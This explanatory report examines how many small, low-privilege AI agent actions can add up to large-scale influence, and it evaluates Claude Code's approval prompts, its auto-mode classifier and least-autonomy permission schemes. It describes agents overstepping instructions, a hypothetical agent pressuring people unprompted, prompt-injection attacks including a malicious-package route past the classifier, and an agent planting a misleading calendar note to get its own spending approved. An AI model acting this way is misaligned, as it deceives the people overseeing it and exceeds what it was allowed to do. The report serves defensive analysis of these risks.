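# How many small, low-privilege actions by AI agents can add up to large-scale influence

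## How small actions combine, and when they do not

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools such as email, a calendar, a browser or an API (an interface through which programs send one another requests) to carry out tasks. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) applies the term to systems that join a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to ordinary software that can call and run outside tools. Much of what an agent does with those tools is minor, such as sending a reminder, accepting an invitation or writing a post. Security rules usually judge such actions one at a time, but the actions' effects on people can add up and sometimes change what a population does or what a public body decides.

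An AI assistant with a million users might be able to do only three things for each user: add events to their calendar, send them notifications, and post messages in their name. A reviewer would find nothing to object to in any one of these actions. But if the assistant adds the same public meeting to the calendar of every user in a city, the hall may fill, and if it words its vaccine reminders a little better, thousands more people may go to the clinic.

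NIST's *Permission*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute, defines the word as authorization to perform some action on a system. In practice, a permission covers a type of action on a resource, such as adding events to a calendar. NIST's *least privilege* entry gives the usual rule for granting permissions, which is to restrict each user or program to the minimum that its tasks require. A low-privilege action is one that ordinary users may take without special approval and that does little by itself. The imagined assistant takes only low-privilege actions, and it also satisfies least privilege because it must be able to write to a calendar in order to keep one.

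Least privilege limits which types of action a program may take, but not what those actions do in combination. Each user also grants access to only one calendar, so the company that runs the assistant can reach a million calendars without any user having granted access on that scale.

The combined effect of a set of actions is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without any of them. The number of actions is a poor measure of this effect, since a million notifications that nobody reads have a combined effect of zero. Measuring the effect requires a comparison group of similar people or cases that were not exposed to the actions.

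### Five ways of adding up

The simplest case is a small effect on many people. A nudge, such as a reminder, changes how a choice looks to the person making it without changing the options or their prices. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) found that nudges had an average effect of 1.4 percentage points across 126 trials, most of them far larger than a laboratory study. Suppose a reminder raises the share of people who keep an appointment by that much, from 17.0% to 18.4%. Among a million people, 184,000 would come instead of 170,000, so the reminders would change 14,000 decisions if the effect holds at that scale. Nobody could identify those 14,000 people, because all 184,000 got the same message and most would have come without it.

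Small effects can also accumulate in one person. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), a month-long study of people who discussed misinformation with a chatbot, agreement with the AI rose from 23.0% to 28.5% of participants' tracked conversational behaviour, while independent thinking stayed at about 7%. In *Tailored to you* (2026), a study over repeated sessions, participants in every experimental group reported growing closer to the chatbot and told it more about themselves. Neither result shows that people acted differently afterwards, and some of the added agreement may have been justified. But both changes took weeks to appear. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, argue that single-session tests will therefore pass models that do harm through repeated small nudges.

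A small influence can change the outcome when a decision is close. Southern California's air quality board once split 7–5 after receiving some 20,000 emails. One switched vote would have made a tie, and two would have reversed the result. Had the split been 9–3, two switches would have changed only the count. Two changed votes may therefore matter more than 14,000 changed appointments. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) applies the same reasoning to skills. A group that lacks the expertise to attack an unfamiliar computer system may give up. The attack may become feasible if an AI system explains the architecture, interprets some logs and adapts existing code, each of which is acceptable help.

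Influence can also spread from person to person. The sociologist Mark Granovetter, in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), defined a person's threshold as the number or proportion of others who must act before that person does. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, retell his best-known example. In a crowd of 100, one person has a threshold of 0 and will start a riot alone, one has a threshold of 1, one of 2, and so on up to 99. The first person sets off the person with threshold 1, those two set off the next, and eventually all 100 riot. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the riot would end with one participant, because everyone else would be waiting for a second rioter. In that case, a message that lowered this one person's threshold back to 1 would increase the number of rioters from one to 100.

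This result is fragile because Granovetter derived it for people who follow their thresholds exactly. When Macy and Evtushenko let their simulated people deviate slightly, in about 3% of cases on average, most of the sensitivity to any one threshold disappeared. Some crowds with no one willing to act first also began to act without a push. An operator would probably waste effort looking for one pivotal person. A network of agents that slightly lowered many people's thresholds would be a more serious concern, though neither study tested this on real people.

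The remaining way small actions combine is slower, with an agent gradually gaining trust or access. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports figures from Anthropic on its programming agent, Claude Code. New users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and after roughly 750 sessions the share passes 40%. People who stay for 750 sessions may have been more trusting from the start, so some of that rise may not be trust the agent gained. Tiredness can also lead users to approve more. Michael and Roesner note that users often grant too much when prompts overwhelm them. When access grows, unlike in the other ways of combining, the early actions need not affect the outcome directly, because they increase how much the later ones can do.

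These processes can reinforce one another. A user who has come to trust the assistant is more likely to act on its reminders and pass its messages on. In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, Bales (2025) makes a similar but much broader claim, that the harms of AI could interact to produce a total harm greater than the sum of the individual harms. He argues only that this is plausible enough to explore.

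### What breaks the sum

The figure of 14,000 came from a multiplication, and multiplications of this sort usually come out too high.

One reason is displacement, where an action shifts behaviour to another time or place without increasing the total. In *Scaling Nudges*, Saccardo, Dai and colleagues (2025) reanalysed a large trial of text reminders for COVID-19 vaccination among patients of UCLA Health, a Californian hospital system. Within four weeks, the reminders had raised vaccinations at UCLA Health by 2.8 percentage points. The effect fell to 1.0 point when the researchers counted vaccinations anywhere in California, because some patients would otherwise have gone elsewhere. Over eight weeks it was 0.05 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero, because most of the rest would have been vaccinated later anyway. Among a million people, these effects would amount to 28,000, 10,000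 or 500 extra vaccinations, depending on where and for how long one counts. Someone with access only to the hospital's records would report the largest number in good faith. Displacement can still matter, since an earlier dose has some value in a pandemic, and an agent trying to fill a hall on a given evening may only need to draw people from other places or times.

People also learn to dismiss repetitive messages without reading them. Click rates on notifications built from a fixed template typically fall by 15–25% over 30 days, according to *LLM-Based Intelligent Notification Composition* (2026). AI agents may reduce this decline by varying the wording. The same paper cites a system whose constantly reworded, AI-written messages held engagement 18% above the template versions after four weeks. But a click doesn't show that a message changed someone's decision, and even when messages do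 change behavior, the effect may end when they stop. In the trial reported in *A Notification Based Nudge for Handling Excessive Smartphone Use* (2025), notifications about phone use cut participants' average use from about 41.4 hours a week to 39.0, but a week after the notifications stopped, it was 42.4.

Opposing actions cancel out. If one campaign's assistants raise support for a measure by 1.4 points and a rival's lower it by the same amount, total support does not change. The assistants have still influenced as many as 28,000 people in a population of a million, but someone tracking only total support would not detect it.

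Finally, others respond to the influence, as when a board learns that one firm wrote most of its mail and discounts that mail. But responses don't always restore the old balance. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop where AI agents did the buying, then gave a seller an AI agent to rewrite a product description. Products with rewritten descriptions gained an average of 2.5 to 6 percentage points of market share, depending on which model was shopping. The seller's response exploited the buying agents' habits and added a new influence to the existing one.

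### Why copies may lean the same way

Whether a million small influences add up to a large one depends largely on whether they push in the same direction. Suppose each of a million assistants shifts its user's choice by one unit, up or down at random. Most of the shifts cancel, and the typical total is the square root of a million, or 1,000 units. If every assistant also has a bias of one hundredth of a unit in the same direction, the bias adds 10,000 units. That is ten times the typical total from the random shifts, even though the bias is only a hundredth the size of the random shift for any single user and practically impossible to detect there.

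Human advisers differ in training, mood and experience, so their errors partly cancel. A million copies of one model share the same training, so they are likely to share the same quirks. In the mock shop of Allouah and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 chose one fitness watch in 45% of trials, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose it in about 25%. Over a million purchases, that 20-point gap would shift 200,000 sales. All three models also favoured products in the top row of the page, and telling an agent to ignore position made little difference. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's preference flipped from the bottom row to the top, so a routine update can redirect every copy at once. The trials tested 2025 models choosing among eight products for a shopper with no stated wishes. Real users give their agents different instructions, which should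 make their choices vary somewhat more.

Switching between models helps only to a limited extent, because different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with one third by chance. More accurate models had more correlated errors, even across companies. The paper also simulated a job market of up to 20 firms, each interviewing the top quarter of applicants. If the firms ranked people at random, all 20 would turn away 0.75 to the power of 20, or about 0.3%, of applicants. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, around 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, although no firm did more than decline to interview them. Part of the gap between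 0.3% and 20% is harmless, since any competent recruiters would agree to some extent on who fits a job.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports a similar result for forecasts. On 568 yes-or-no questions about future events, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect one. Human forecasters' errors usually correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. By a standard formula, averaging n equally noisy forecasts whose errors correlate at r reduces error as much as averaging n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. Three forecasters are therefore equivalent to about 2.1 independent ones at a correlation of 0.2, but only about 1.2 at 0.77.

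The comparison probably exaggerates the difference. Spiro took the human range from earlier research, not from the same questions, and measured every model's error against the same outcome, which alone raises the correlation. For example, the errors of three forecasters who answered 50% to every question would correlate perfectly. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues more generally that estimates of excess agreement between models can almost disappear when the analyst picks a different baseline. A shared lean in the models also need not reach people. Spiro looked for one in human forecasts made before and after the launch of ChatGPT and did not detect it, although the test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the estimated size.

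### Who meant it to happen

Small actions can add up to the same large effect in three ways. An operator may plan the effect, for example by running a fake account network, a set of accounts under common direction that pose as separate people. An agent may also pursue it on its own. For example, an agent told to raise attendance at a meeting may discover that messages hinting at a neighbour's disapproval work best, and send them though nobody asked it to pressure people. Or nobody may have planned the effect, and it comes from many people using similar systems for their own purposes.

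Bales similarly separates harms into misuse, accidents and systemic harms. Systemic harms are diffuse changes that no single agent brings about. Misuse corresponds to an operator's harmful plan, and systemic harm corresponds to influence that nobody planned. An agent that pursues influence for itself is harder to classify, because the system may be working as its designers built it. Such an agent leaves traces in its record of actions, and an operator leaves instructions, but unplanned influence may leave no evidence except the combined effect of the actions.

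Grisold and Schneider (2026), in *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics*, study this unplanned kind. They worry that when millions of people consult the same few systems, the answers quietly shape what seems reasonable or normal. In their 50,000 simulated group discussions, a chatbot instructed to stay neutral moved opinions more in groups of similar people than in mixed ones. Language models played both the humans and the chatbot, so the results are hypotheses about people, and the researchers present them as such.

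Assessing a real case therefore requires asking how large the effect was and who could have seen the total. A user of the imagined assistant sees one calendar, and a permission check covers one action. The company that runs the assistant has a record of every action, but without a comparison group it can't tell from that record what the assistant changed. Companies have little commercial reason to look further. Anderson and colleagues observe that companies tune their systems to satisfy each user and, at best, leave effects on the population to audits after the fact. If ten companies each ran such an assistant for 100,000 people, none would have even the full record.

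## Approval prompts in Claude Code: checking one action at a time

Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures on how its programming agent, Claude Code, gets permission to act and how well people supervise it. Claude Code does much of its work through shell commands, typed instructions that can do anything from listing files to erasing them. One bad command can do a lot of damage, so this setting favours checking actions one at a time.

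### How an action gets approved

Someone who connects a Google account to Claude signs in once. Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors* explains that Claude can then create calendar events, manage attendee lists and send email, within the owner's existing permissions. Separate controls determine whether Claude has to ask before taking these actions.

In Manual mode, Claude Code asks the user before most actions that change files, run shell commands or use the network. A typical prompt shows a short description ("Run the test suite") and the exact command. The user can answer yes or no, and can usually also answer yes and tell Claude Code not to ask again. For a shell command, this last answer saves a rule that allows later commands of the same form to run in that project without a prompt. Users can also write rules by hand, including rules that forbid an action or always force a prompt.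 When several rules match, one that forbids the action overrides one that forces a prompt, and both override one that allows it.

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (March 2026) introduced an alternative in which software answers the prompts. Claude Code still applies the user's rules first, but it suspends any allow-rule broad enough to let arbitrary code run. It then allows file reads and most edits inside the project folder, which the user can review later. Nearly everything else goes to a classifier, a second AI model that allows or blocks each action. When the classifier blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and usually looks for another way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the manual prompts return.

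In Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls (its requests to use a tool), but not the agent's explanations, because the agent might otherwise persuade it to allow an action it should block. A fast yes-or-no pass stops anything doubtful, and a slower pass reasons about whatever the fast one stopped. On 10,000 real tool calls from Anthropic employees' sessions, the slower pass cut the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%. But in 52 real cases where the agent had overstepped its instructions, the share that got through rose from 6.6% to 17%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to it.

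### 1,053 testers and one dangerous command

On 14 August 2026, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most paid plans for individuals and small teams. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) supports the change mainly with an experiment on how often people catch a dangerous command.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what it told them was a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each tester's session in a test environment, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm. The vendor recorded each tester's answer, and Anthropic compared the answers with auto mode's decisions on the same commands.

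The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers refused only six that auto mode allowed, so both caught 137 and neither caught 110. If the testers had also reviewed everything auto mode let through, and behaved the same way, the total caught would have risen only from 937 to 943. Testers refused about 5% of the commands that auto mode missed, well below their overall rate, so those commands may have looked less alarming to people too.

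Approval fatigue, the habit of clicking yes after many similar requests, seems to explain part of the testers' poor result. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people, and those who clicked fastest may also have been the most likely to reach 50 prompts. Fatigue doesn't explain most of the failure, since testers already missed about 83% of the dangerous commands early in a session.

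The gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large to dismiss, though real users may do better than the testers did. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they would have lost nothing if a folder had been erased, and some may have assumed, correctly, that nothing in a test environment could do damage. A developer with a week's work at stake probably reads more carefully. Anthropic also commissioned the study and sells the product, which is worth more to customers if it can run for hours unattended. A catch rate also means little without a false-alarm rate, since a check that blocked everything would score 100%. The 0.4% false-alarm rate from March is reassuring, but it describes an earlier version of the check, used by Anthropic's own staff.

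Evidence from real work supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. Anthropic used a model to grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But users choose their own mode, and some choose manual approval for their most dangerous work, which would make manual approval look worse than it is. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who leaves auto mode and checks every tool call by hand when he works on live infrastructure.

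Two outside firms also tested the check. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. The share that the classifier missed fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Trajectory Labs tried prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. None of its 720 attempts succeeded against any of the three Claude models it tested in auto mode. Even with permission checks switched off, only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, so the models' own resistance probably explains most of this result.

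In a blog post with the same title as Anthropic's, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the software developer Willison (2026) agreed that the automatic check is better than constantly asking people for approval. He also pointed to the 11% it missed and wanted more independent confirmation of the prompt-injection results. He doubted that any version of auto mode could stop a malicious software package whose instructions tell the agent to fetch some files before running the tests. The instruction would look like ordinary setup, and the code that steals the data would be in the files the agent fetched.

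### Do people review plans better than prompts?

Anthropic reports that people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts in everyday use; in March it put the figure at 93%. This approval rate is much weaker evidence of poor review than the experiment is. If one prompt in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of prompts. Users who refuse 3% may be refusing far more than safety requires and still approving the dangerous ones.

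By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had manually created an allow-rule for shell commands. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed anything run through an interpreter such as Python's, which is much the same in practice because a Python program can do almost anything a shell command can. If those are shares of all users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote an extremely broad one. The share of users with such rules was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission prompts switched off. For many users, then, the alternative to the automatic check is no check at all, so the comparison with a careful human reviewer hardly applies.

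Claude Code can study a project and propose a plan before it edits anything. Users reject 39% of these plans but only 3% of approval prompts. Anthropic treats this difference as a sign that people examine plans more closely. They may well do so, because plans come up far less often than prompts and concern the result, which users presumably care about more than the wording of a command.

But many rejections probably have nothing to do with safety. The option that rejects a plan is labeled "No, keep planning", and Anthropic explains that the user then tells Claude what to change. A developer might reject a plan because they want a different database or want the tests written first. Users can also reject successive versions of the same plan. If every plan eventually won approval, a 39% rejection rate would mean about 0.64 rejections per approved plan, which is ordinary back and forth between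 colleagues.

The 39% does not show that people catch more danger in plans. That still needs to be tested, for example by hiding a dangerous step in a plan and counting how many people object. A plan may also leave the danger out, because it only outlines the work and the exact commands come later. In the usual menu, the first option for approving a plan switches the session to auto mode, so the user may never see those commands.

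Plans do make combined effects easier to see than separate prompts. An agent that writes to all 400 members of a club would produce 400 harmless-looking prompts, whereas a plan could show the total, and the user might ask whether 400 people need the message. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes both approaches in the manual mode of its browser agent. In the older side panel, the user approves a plan that lists the websites Claude will visit. In the newer panel, there is no plan, and Claude asks before each action. Even a good plan covers only one user's task, so it would not show that a thousand other people's agents were about to write to the same club.

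### Why a polite invitation gets through

Anthropic built the classifier to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. The default rules cover actions such as deleting cloud storage in bulk, overwriting the history of a shared project, granting access to others and sending confidential data elsewhere. A user's request can authorise some blocked actions if it is specific enough, though a few rules apply whatever the user says. In Anthropic's example, a request to "clean up the repo" does not authorise overwriting a project's history, but a request for that exact action does.

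The rules in Anthropic's documentation also block messages that disclose sensitive details the user did not clear for that recipient, and comments that work as commands to an automated system, for example to release new software. An invitation to a public meeting does neither. If the user asked for it, the agent has authority to send it, and the recipient is free to decline. An ordinary post on a site the user named would normally pass for similar reasons. It is less clear whether an invitation would pass if the agent thought of it, because Anthropic instructs the classifier to treat whatever the agent chose on its own as unauthorised.

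This is an inference from the rules, since Anthropic's tests used dangerous commands and planted attacks, not invitations. But at least one customer behaves as though it is right. An engineering manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, told Vorwerck that he had configured auto mode not to approve Slack messages or emails to other people. He would have had little reason to do so if the default settings already stopped them.

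On 22 October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would start rolling out the following week as the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Claude can reach calendars and mailboxes through these apps, so an email that used to wait for the user's click can now go out unless an automatic classifier flags it or the user's organisation requires approval. *Get started with Claude Cowork*, Anthropic's guide to its agent for office work, explains that in auto mode a tool set to "Always allow" runs without review unless its connector marks it as destructive. If a user put a calendar tool on that setting, Claude could send invitations that neither a person nor a classifier had checked.

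Users can go back to manual approval, or set a particular tool to "Always ask" where that option is available. Anthropic advises people to watch closely when Claude sends messages in their name. Anthropic also notes that the safety figures published with the August change come only from Claude Code. Those figures describe people reviewing technical commands. People may read an email to a colleague much more carefully before sending it, in which case replacing their review with a classifier would help less.

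### What a perfect check would still miss

Reviewing actions one at a time suits the dangers Anthropic had in mind. A command that deletes a live database does its harm at once, so a check just before it runs can prevent all of the harm and needs no information about what other users are doing. Anthropic reports that in one internal incident, auto mode stopped Claude from shutting down training jobs running on hundreds of processors.

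The classifier can also connect steps within a session. If an agent writes a program to a file and then runs it, the classifier evaluates the program as well as the harmless-looking command that starts it. It also receives the agent's earlier tool calls, so it might detect 400 emails sent in one afternoon. But the default rules in Anthropic's documentation set no limit on ordinary messages, and the counter that brings back manual prompts includes only blocked actions, so acceptable messages would not raise it.

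Giving the decision to one model may also remove a crude safeguard, which is that many people judge the same command separately. Suppose a harmful command reaches the agents of 20 users, and each user has the testers' 13.6% chance of refusing it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one refuses is about 95%, and that person may warn the others. At the 5% rate seen after 50 prompts, it is still about 64%. Both figures are optimistic, because some commands would fool almost everybody. A classifier is far better on average, but that average can hide a repeated mistake, because if the classifier misjudges the command once, it will probably misjudge it for most of the 20 users.

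Ordinary messages may add up to large-scale influence without the classifier making any mistakes. If the imagined assistant invites its million users to the same public meeting, the classifier should allow every invitation, so raising its catch rate from 89% to 100% would not block any of them. Stricter rules would help little, because an invitation that helps draw a large crowd can be identical to one that only serves routine scheduling, and a single session does not show how many were sent. The classifier cannot usually see whether the recipient accepted, either, because Anthropic withholds most tool results from it to keep out hostile text.

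Counting similar messages across sessions requires monitoring. Approving each action also does not show what an agent's permissions allow in combination. A proposal called least autonomy is meant to measure this.

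## Least autonomy: a proposal to measure what permissions allow together

Two permissions can each be safe alone and dangerous together. A payroll clerk who can both prepare and authorise paychecks can pay himself any amount without anyone else's approval. Long before AI agents, businesses guarded against this with separation of duty, the rule that nobody should hold enough permissions to misuse a system alone. NIST's glossary entry *SoD* describes a static form, in which one person can never hold both roles, and a dynamic form, in which the system checks when someone tries to act. Under a dynamic two-person rule, for example, either of two managers may start a payment, but the same manager may not also complete it.

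Separation of duty reduces abuse "without collusion", according to the US federal security control as given in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5*, because a thief needs an accomplice. That protection may be weaker when both roles belong to AI agents. If the agents run on the same model, or on models that make similar errors, one misleading invoice could fool them both without any collusion. *NIST 800-53 AC-5* also says that violations can span several systems. For example, an agent might prepare payments in the accounting software and approve them by email, and neither system's administrator would see anything wrong.

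### When past access decides what comes next

Some conflicts of interest depend on what a person has already seen. An analyst at a financial firm may advise either of two rival oil companies, but once she has read one company's confidential plans, she may not advise the other. *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (Brewer and Nash, 1989) turned this practice into a rule that a computer can apply. The firm sorts its clients into groups of competitors, and a new analyst may open any client's files. Once she has opened Oil Company A's files, the system blocks her from opening Oil Company B's, though she can still open a bank's. A fixed list of permissions can't express this rule, because the system has to remember what each person has opened.

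Two people can also get around the rule without meaning to. Suppose Alice works with Oil Company A and a bank, while Bob works with Oil Company B and the same bank. If Alice copies something from Oil Company A's files into the bank's files, Bob can read it there and then has information about both oil companies. Brewer and Nash therefore added a rule that nobody may write to one client's files while they can read another client's confidential information.

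Sandhu (1992) pointed out in *Lattice-Based Enforcement of Chinese Walls* that that rule is too strict, since an analyst with two clients could then write nothing. He proposed restricting the programs instead of the analyst. She may work for both clients, but any one program running on her behalf may handle only one client's files. Sandhu saw little point in using computer controls to stop a dishonest analyst, because she could always telephone a newspaper.

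An AI agent is a program, so Sandhu's version would limit it to one client at a time. But it also resembles the analyst, because what it reads stays in its working context and can appear in what it writes next. Starting a new session for each client helps only if the agent's memory does not carry over between sessions.

Ordinary permission systems for agents mostly lack this kind of history. In *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) observe that an agent allowed to read a customer database and send email could leak the database, yet a check on either permission alone would find nothing wrong. They propose judging each new step against everything the agent has done so far, and applying the same checks to all of an organisation's agents. In one of their examples, a bank's advisory agent reads about a pending deal and then gives a task to an agent on the trading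 side. Both stay within their permissions, but the exchange may cross a barrier that the bank is supposed to maintain between the two sides. The paper reports no experiments, and its proposal requires someone to specify which sequences of actions are forbidden.

### Measuring the distance between two actions

In *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, Parisel (2026) tries to find dangerous combinations of permissions before any agent runs. Least privilege limits what an agent can access directly, and least autonomy also limits what it might bring about through other agents it can influence.

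The method starts with a tree of every resource the organisation's agents can access. The root is the whole organisation, the first level might hold its divisions and the next their departments, and each branch ends in a single resource, such as a calendar or a payment queue. Each resource also has a sensitivity label, which records whether it raises concerns about confidentiality (who may see it), integrity (whether it is correct) or both, and whether it involves using something or approving its use by others. A resource inherits the labels above it in the tree in addition to its own, so a file in a confidential folder counts as confidential.

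The distance between two actions depends on where the branches of their resources meet. If D is the depth of the lowest branch that contains both resources, with the root at depth 0, then

ultra(u,v) = 2^-(2D+1)

This gives 0.5 for resources that share only the root, 0.125 for those that meet one level down and about 0.031 for those that meet two levels down. Two actions on the same resource have a distance of zero. Each resource also has a factor F, which runs from 1 for ordinary resources to 2 for the most sensitive, and Parisel multiplies the result by the higher F of the two. A large distance means the two actions are in distant parts of the organisation, involve a sensitive resource, or both.

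The next step is to draw a graph with an arrow from one agent to another wherever the first might influence the second. An arrow is possible if the first agent can write to something the second can read, or if the two can message each other directly. Parisel treats direct messaging as influence in both directions, because a reply can carry instructions too. For contact through a shared resource, the score of a possible arrow is the greatest distance between anything the first agent can write and anything the second can read. The arrow goes into the graph only if this score reaches a threshold the organisation sets.

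Suppose a scheduling agent writes to a shared calendar. A purchasing agent checks the calendar to see what the company will need, then reads and approves purchase requests. The calendar is the point of contact. Purchase approvals are sensitive, so F is 1.5, Parisel's value for approval powers where both confidentiality and integrity matter. If the calendar and the purchase requests meet only at the root, the distance between them is 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. If they belong to the same division and meet one level down, it is 1.5 × 0.125 = 0.1875. With a threshold of 0.5, the pair gets an arrow only in the first case.

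Parisel then counts every action of the purchasing agent, and of any agents further down the arrows, as something the scheduling agent might bring about. The system satisfies least autonomy if it meets three conditions. The distance between each agent's own actions and those it can reach must stay within a set budget, every arrow must be on a list of permitted influences, and no pair of agents may form a dangerous combination. A pair is dangerous, for example, if one agent can influence the other and the other approves its access. If the scheduling agent can spend money that the purchasing agent releases, it might write "supplier deadline today, price agreed with finance" in the calendar and get its own spending approved. This is like the payroll problem, but here the spender only has to influence the approver.

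In Parisel's example of an imaginary company with ten agents, two pairs fail this last condition even though each agent in them is well within its individual budget. A reviewer who examined the agents one at a time would have approved all four.

### What the number leaves out

The score describes possible exposure. Parisel states that an arrow does not show that information ever flowed or that either agent meant harm, and leaves to future work the question of how many of the warnings would be useful. There could be a great many warnings, since most companies will want their agents to cooperate. If every agent in a company can message every other, each may be credited with nearly everything the company can do.

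The threshold is a policy choice, and it determines whether the sensitivity labels have any effect. Resources that meet only at the root always score between 0.5 and 1, and those that meet one level down score between 0.125 and 0.25. Parisel chose the range of F so that sensitivity could never outweigh a level of the tree, so a threshold of 0.5 ignores the labels. It would flag a link between the canteen menu and the staff newsletter if they belonged to different divisions, but not a link between two treasury systems in the same division. Parisel's illustration uses a threshold of 0.21875, at which the labels do make a difference. The nearer purchasing agent, at 0.1875, would still not be flagged, but raising F from 1.5 to 1.75 would be just enough to flag it.

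Moving the purchase requests into the calendar's division would therefore remove the arrow without changing what either agent can do. The misleading calendar entry would still work, but the check for dangerous combinations would miss this pair because it covers only agents connected by arrows. Parisel answers that ordinary local controls should handle close contacts. That seems reasonable for two clerks in the same office, but less reasonable for two agents that act on whatever text they find.

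The method ignores quantity, which is a more serious limitation for large-scale influence. Parisel represents an agent as a set of permitted actions, each tied to a resource and an operation such as reading or writing. One post and a million posts under the same permission get the same score. Adding more resources of the same kind makes no difference either, because the score is a maximum. If a million users' calendars were all in one folder three levels down, no two would be more than 0.016 apart, the same as if there were only two. The method also ignores time and the order of events, which Parisel lists among its limitations.

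The graph also contains agents but no people. If the imagined assistant invites a user to a public meeting and the user goes, the only action that counts is the assistant's write to a calendar. A million assistants could fill the hall this way, and the graph would have no arrows between them, because each would write only to its own user's calendar. So least autonomy might well catch what Parisel designed it to catch, an agent that gets around a company's financial controls, but it would miss most of the ways that small actions add up across a population.

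### Permissions for one task at a time

A simpler way to reduce dangerous combinations is to give an agent fewer permissions to combine. Companies often give an agent every permission its role might require and leave those permissions in place. In *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, Noyan (2026) tested a system that reads each task's description and grants only the permissions the task seems to need. The system limits each department to certain permissions, uses a small language model to choose among them, and then applies rules against particular pairs, such as reading a database and sending web requests.

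The test used written tasks from an invented company with six departments and 15 possible permissions, which Noyan weighted by risk. Compared with granting everything, the department limits alone removed 27.9% of the weighted total, and adding the language model raised this to 84.4%. Adding the model also reduced the agent's average number of permissions from about 11.5 to 2.4, so a hijacked agent would have far fewer to misuse.

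But the 84.4% includes permissions that the task needed and the system wrongly withheld. In 23 of the 100 test tasks, the system withheld at least one necessary permission. Before the experiments, Noyan had decided that a system fit for practical use should withhold a needed permission in fewer than 10% of tasks, and that no more than about one in ten of its grants should be unnecessary. No version met both conditions. Claude Haiku 4.5, a larger general-purpose model, wrongly withheld something in 11% of tasks but granted something unnecessary in 42%, compared with 23% for the small model. People in a real company would probably respond to frequent refusals by asking for broader permissions, much as Claude Code's users wrote broad rules to avoid its approval prompts.

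The rules against pairs had an even bigger drawback. They added nothing while the language model was working, because it never granted a forbidden pair. When Noyan left the model out, to imitate an attacker who had bypassed it, the rules reduced the weighted permissions of three departments by 11.5% to 13.6% and blocked between 6% and 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. The data department lost the largest share of tasks. All its agents could read uploaded files, so the rule stopped them from making web requests, and 28 of 90 tasks failed although none of them needed to read an uploaded file.

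Of the 57 tasks blocked across the three departments, 56 would not have used both permissions in the forbidden pair. Noyan suggests letting the agent hold both and refusing one only after it has used the other, much as Brewer and Nash did with the analyst's files. This would avoid nearly all of these refusals, though Noyan has not tested it with a working agent.

Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, combine this kind of memory with permissions that expire. Their agent starts with very few permissions and borrows more as it needs them, at a price per minute that comes out of a slowly refilling budget. More powerful permissions cost more, and so do repeated requests. Some combinations are forbidden whatever the budget, such as untrusted input, private data and a way to publish, all in one session. In a simulated example, a hijacked coding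 agent asked for access to one more private project every minute. The price of its permissions rose from 3.5 to 49.3 units a minute, and its budget could not cover a ninth project. The system also blocked it from publishing what it had read, even after its access to the private projects had expired, because the session was still marked as exposed to private data.

The simulation only illustrates the design, and the researchers chose its numbers to make the behaviour visible. Sandhu's objection also applies to the memory, since an agent with an honest reason to move private code into a public project would need a special exception. An agent uses up its budget by holding a permission, however often it acts on it. If it borrowed the right to send messages for 20 minutes, it would use the same amount of budget whether it sent one message or 1,200, which is one a second. Parkinson and colleagues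 say that their budget limits exposure and not harm.

### Limits on numbers and audiences

Task-based permissions would do little about the crowded public meeting, because an agent needs permission to send invitations even if it invites only a few neighbours. A separate control has to govern how many invitations agents send and to whom.

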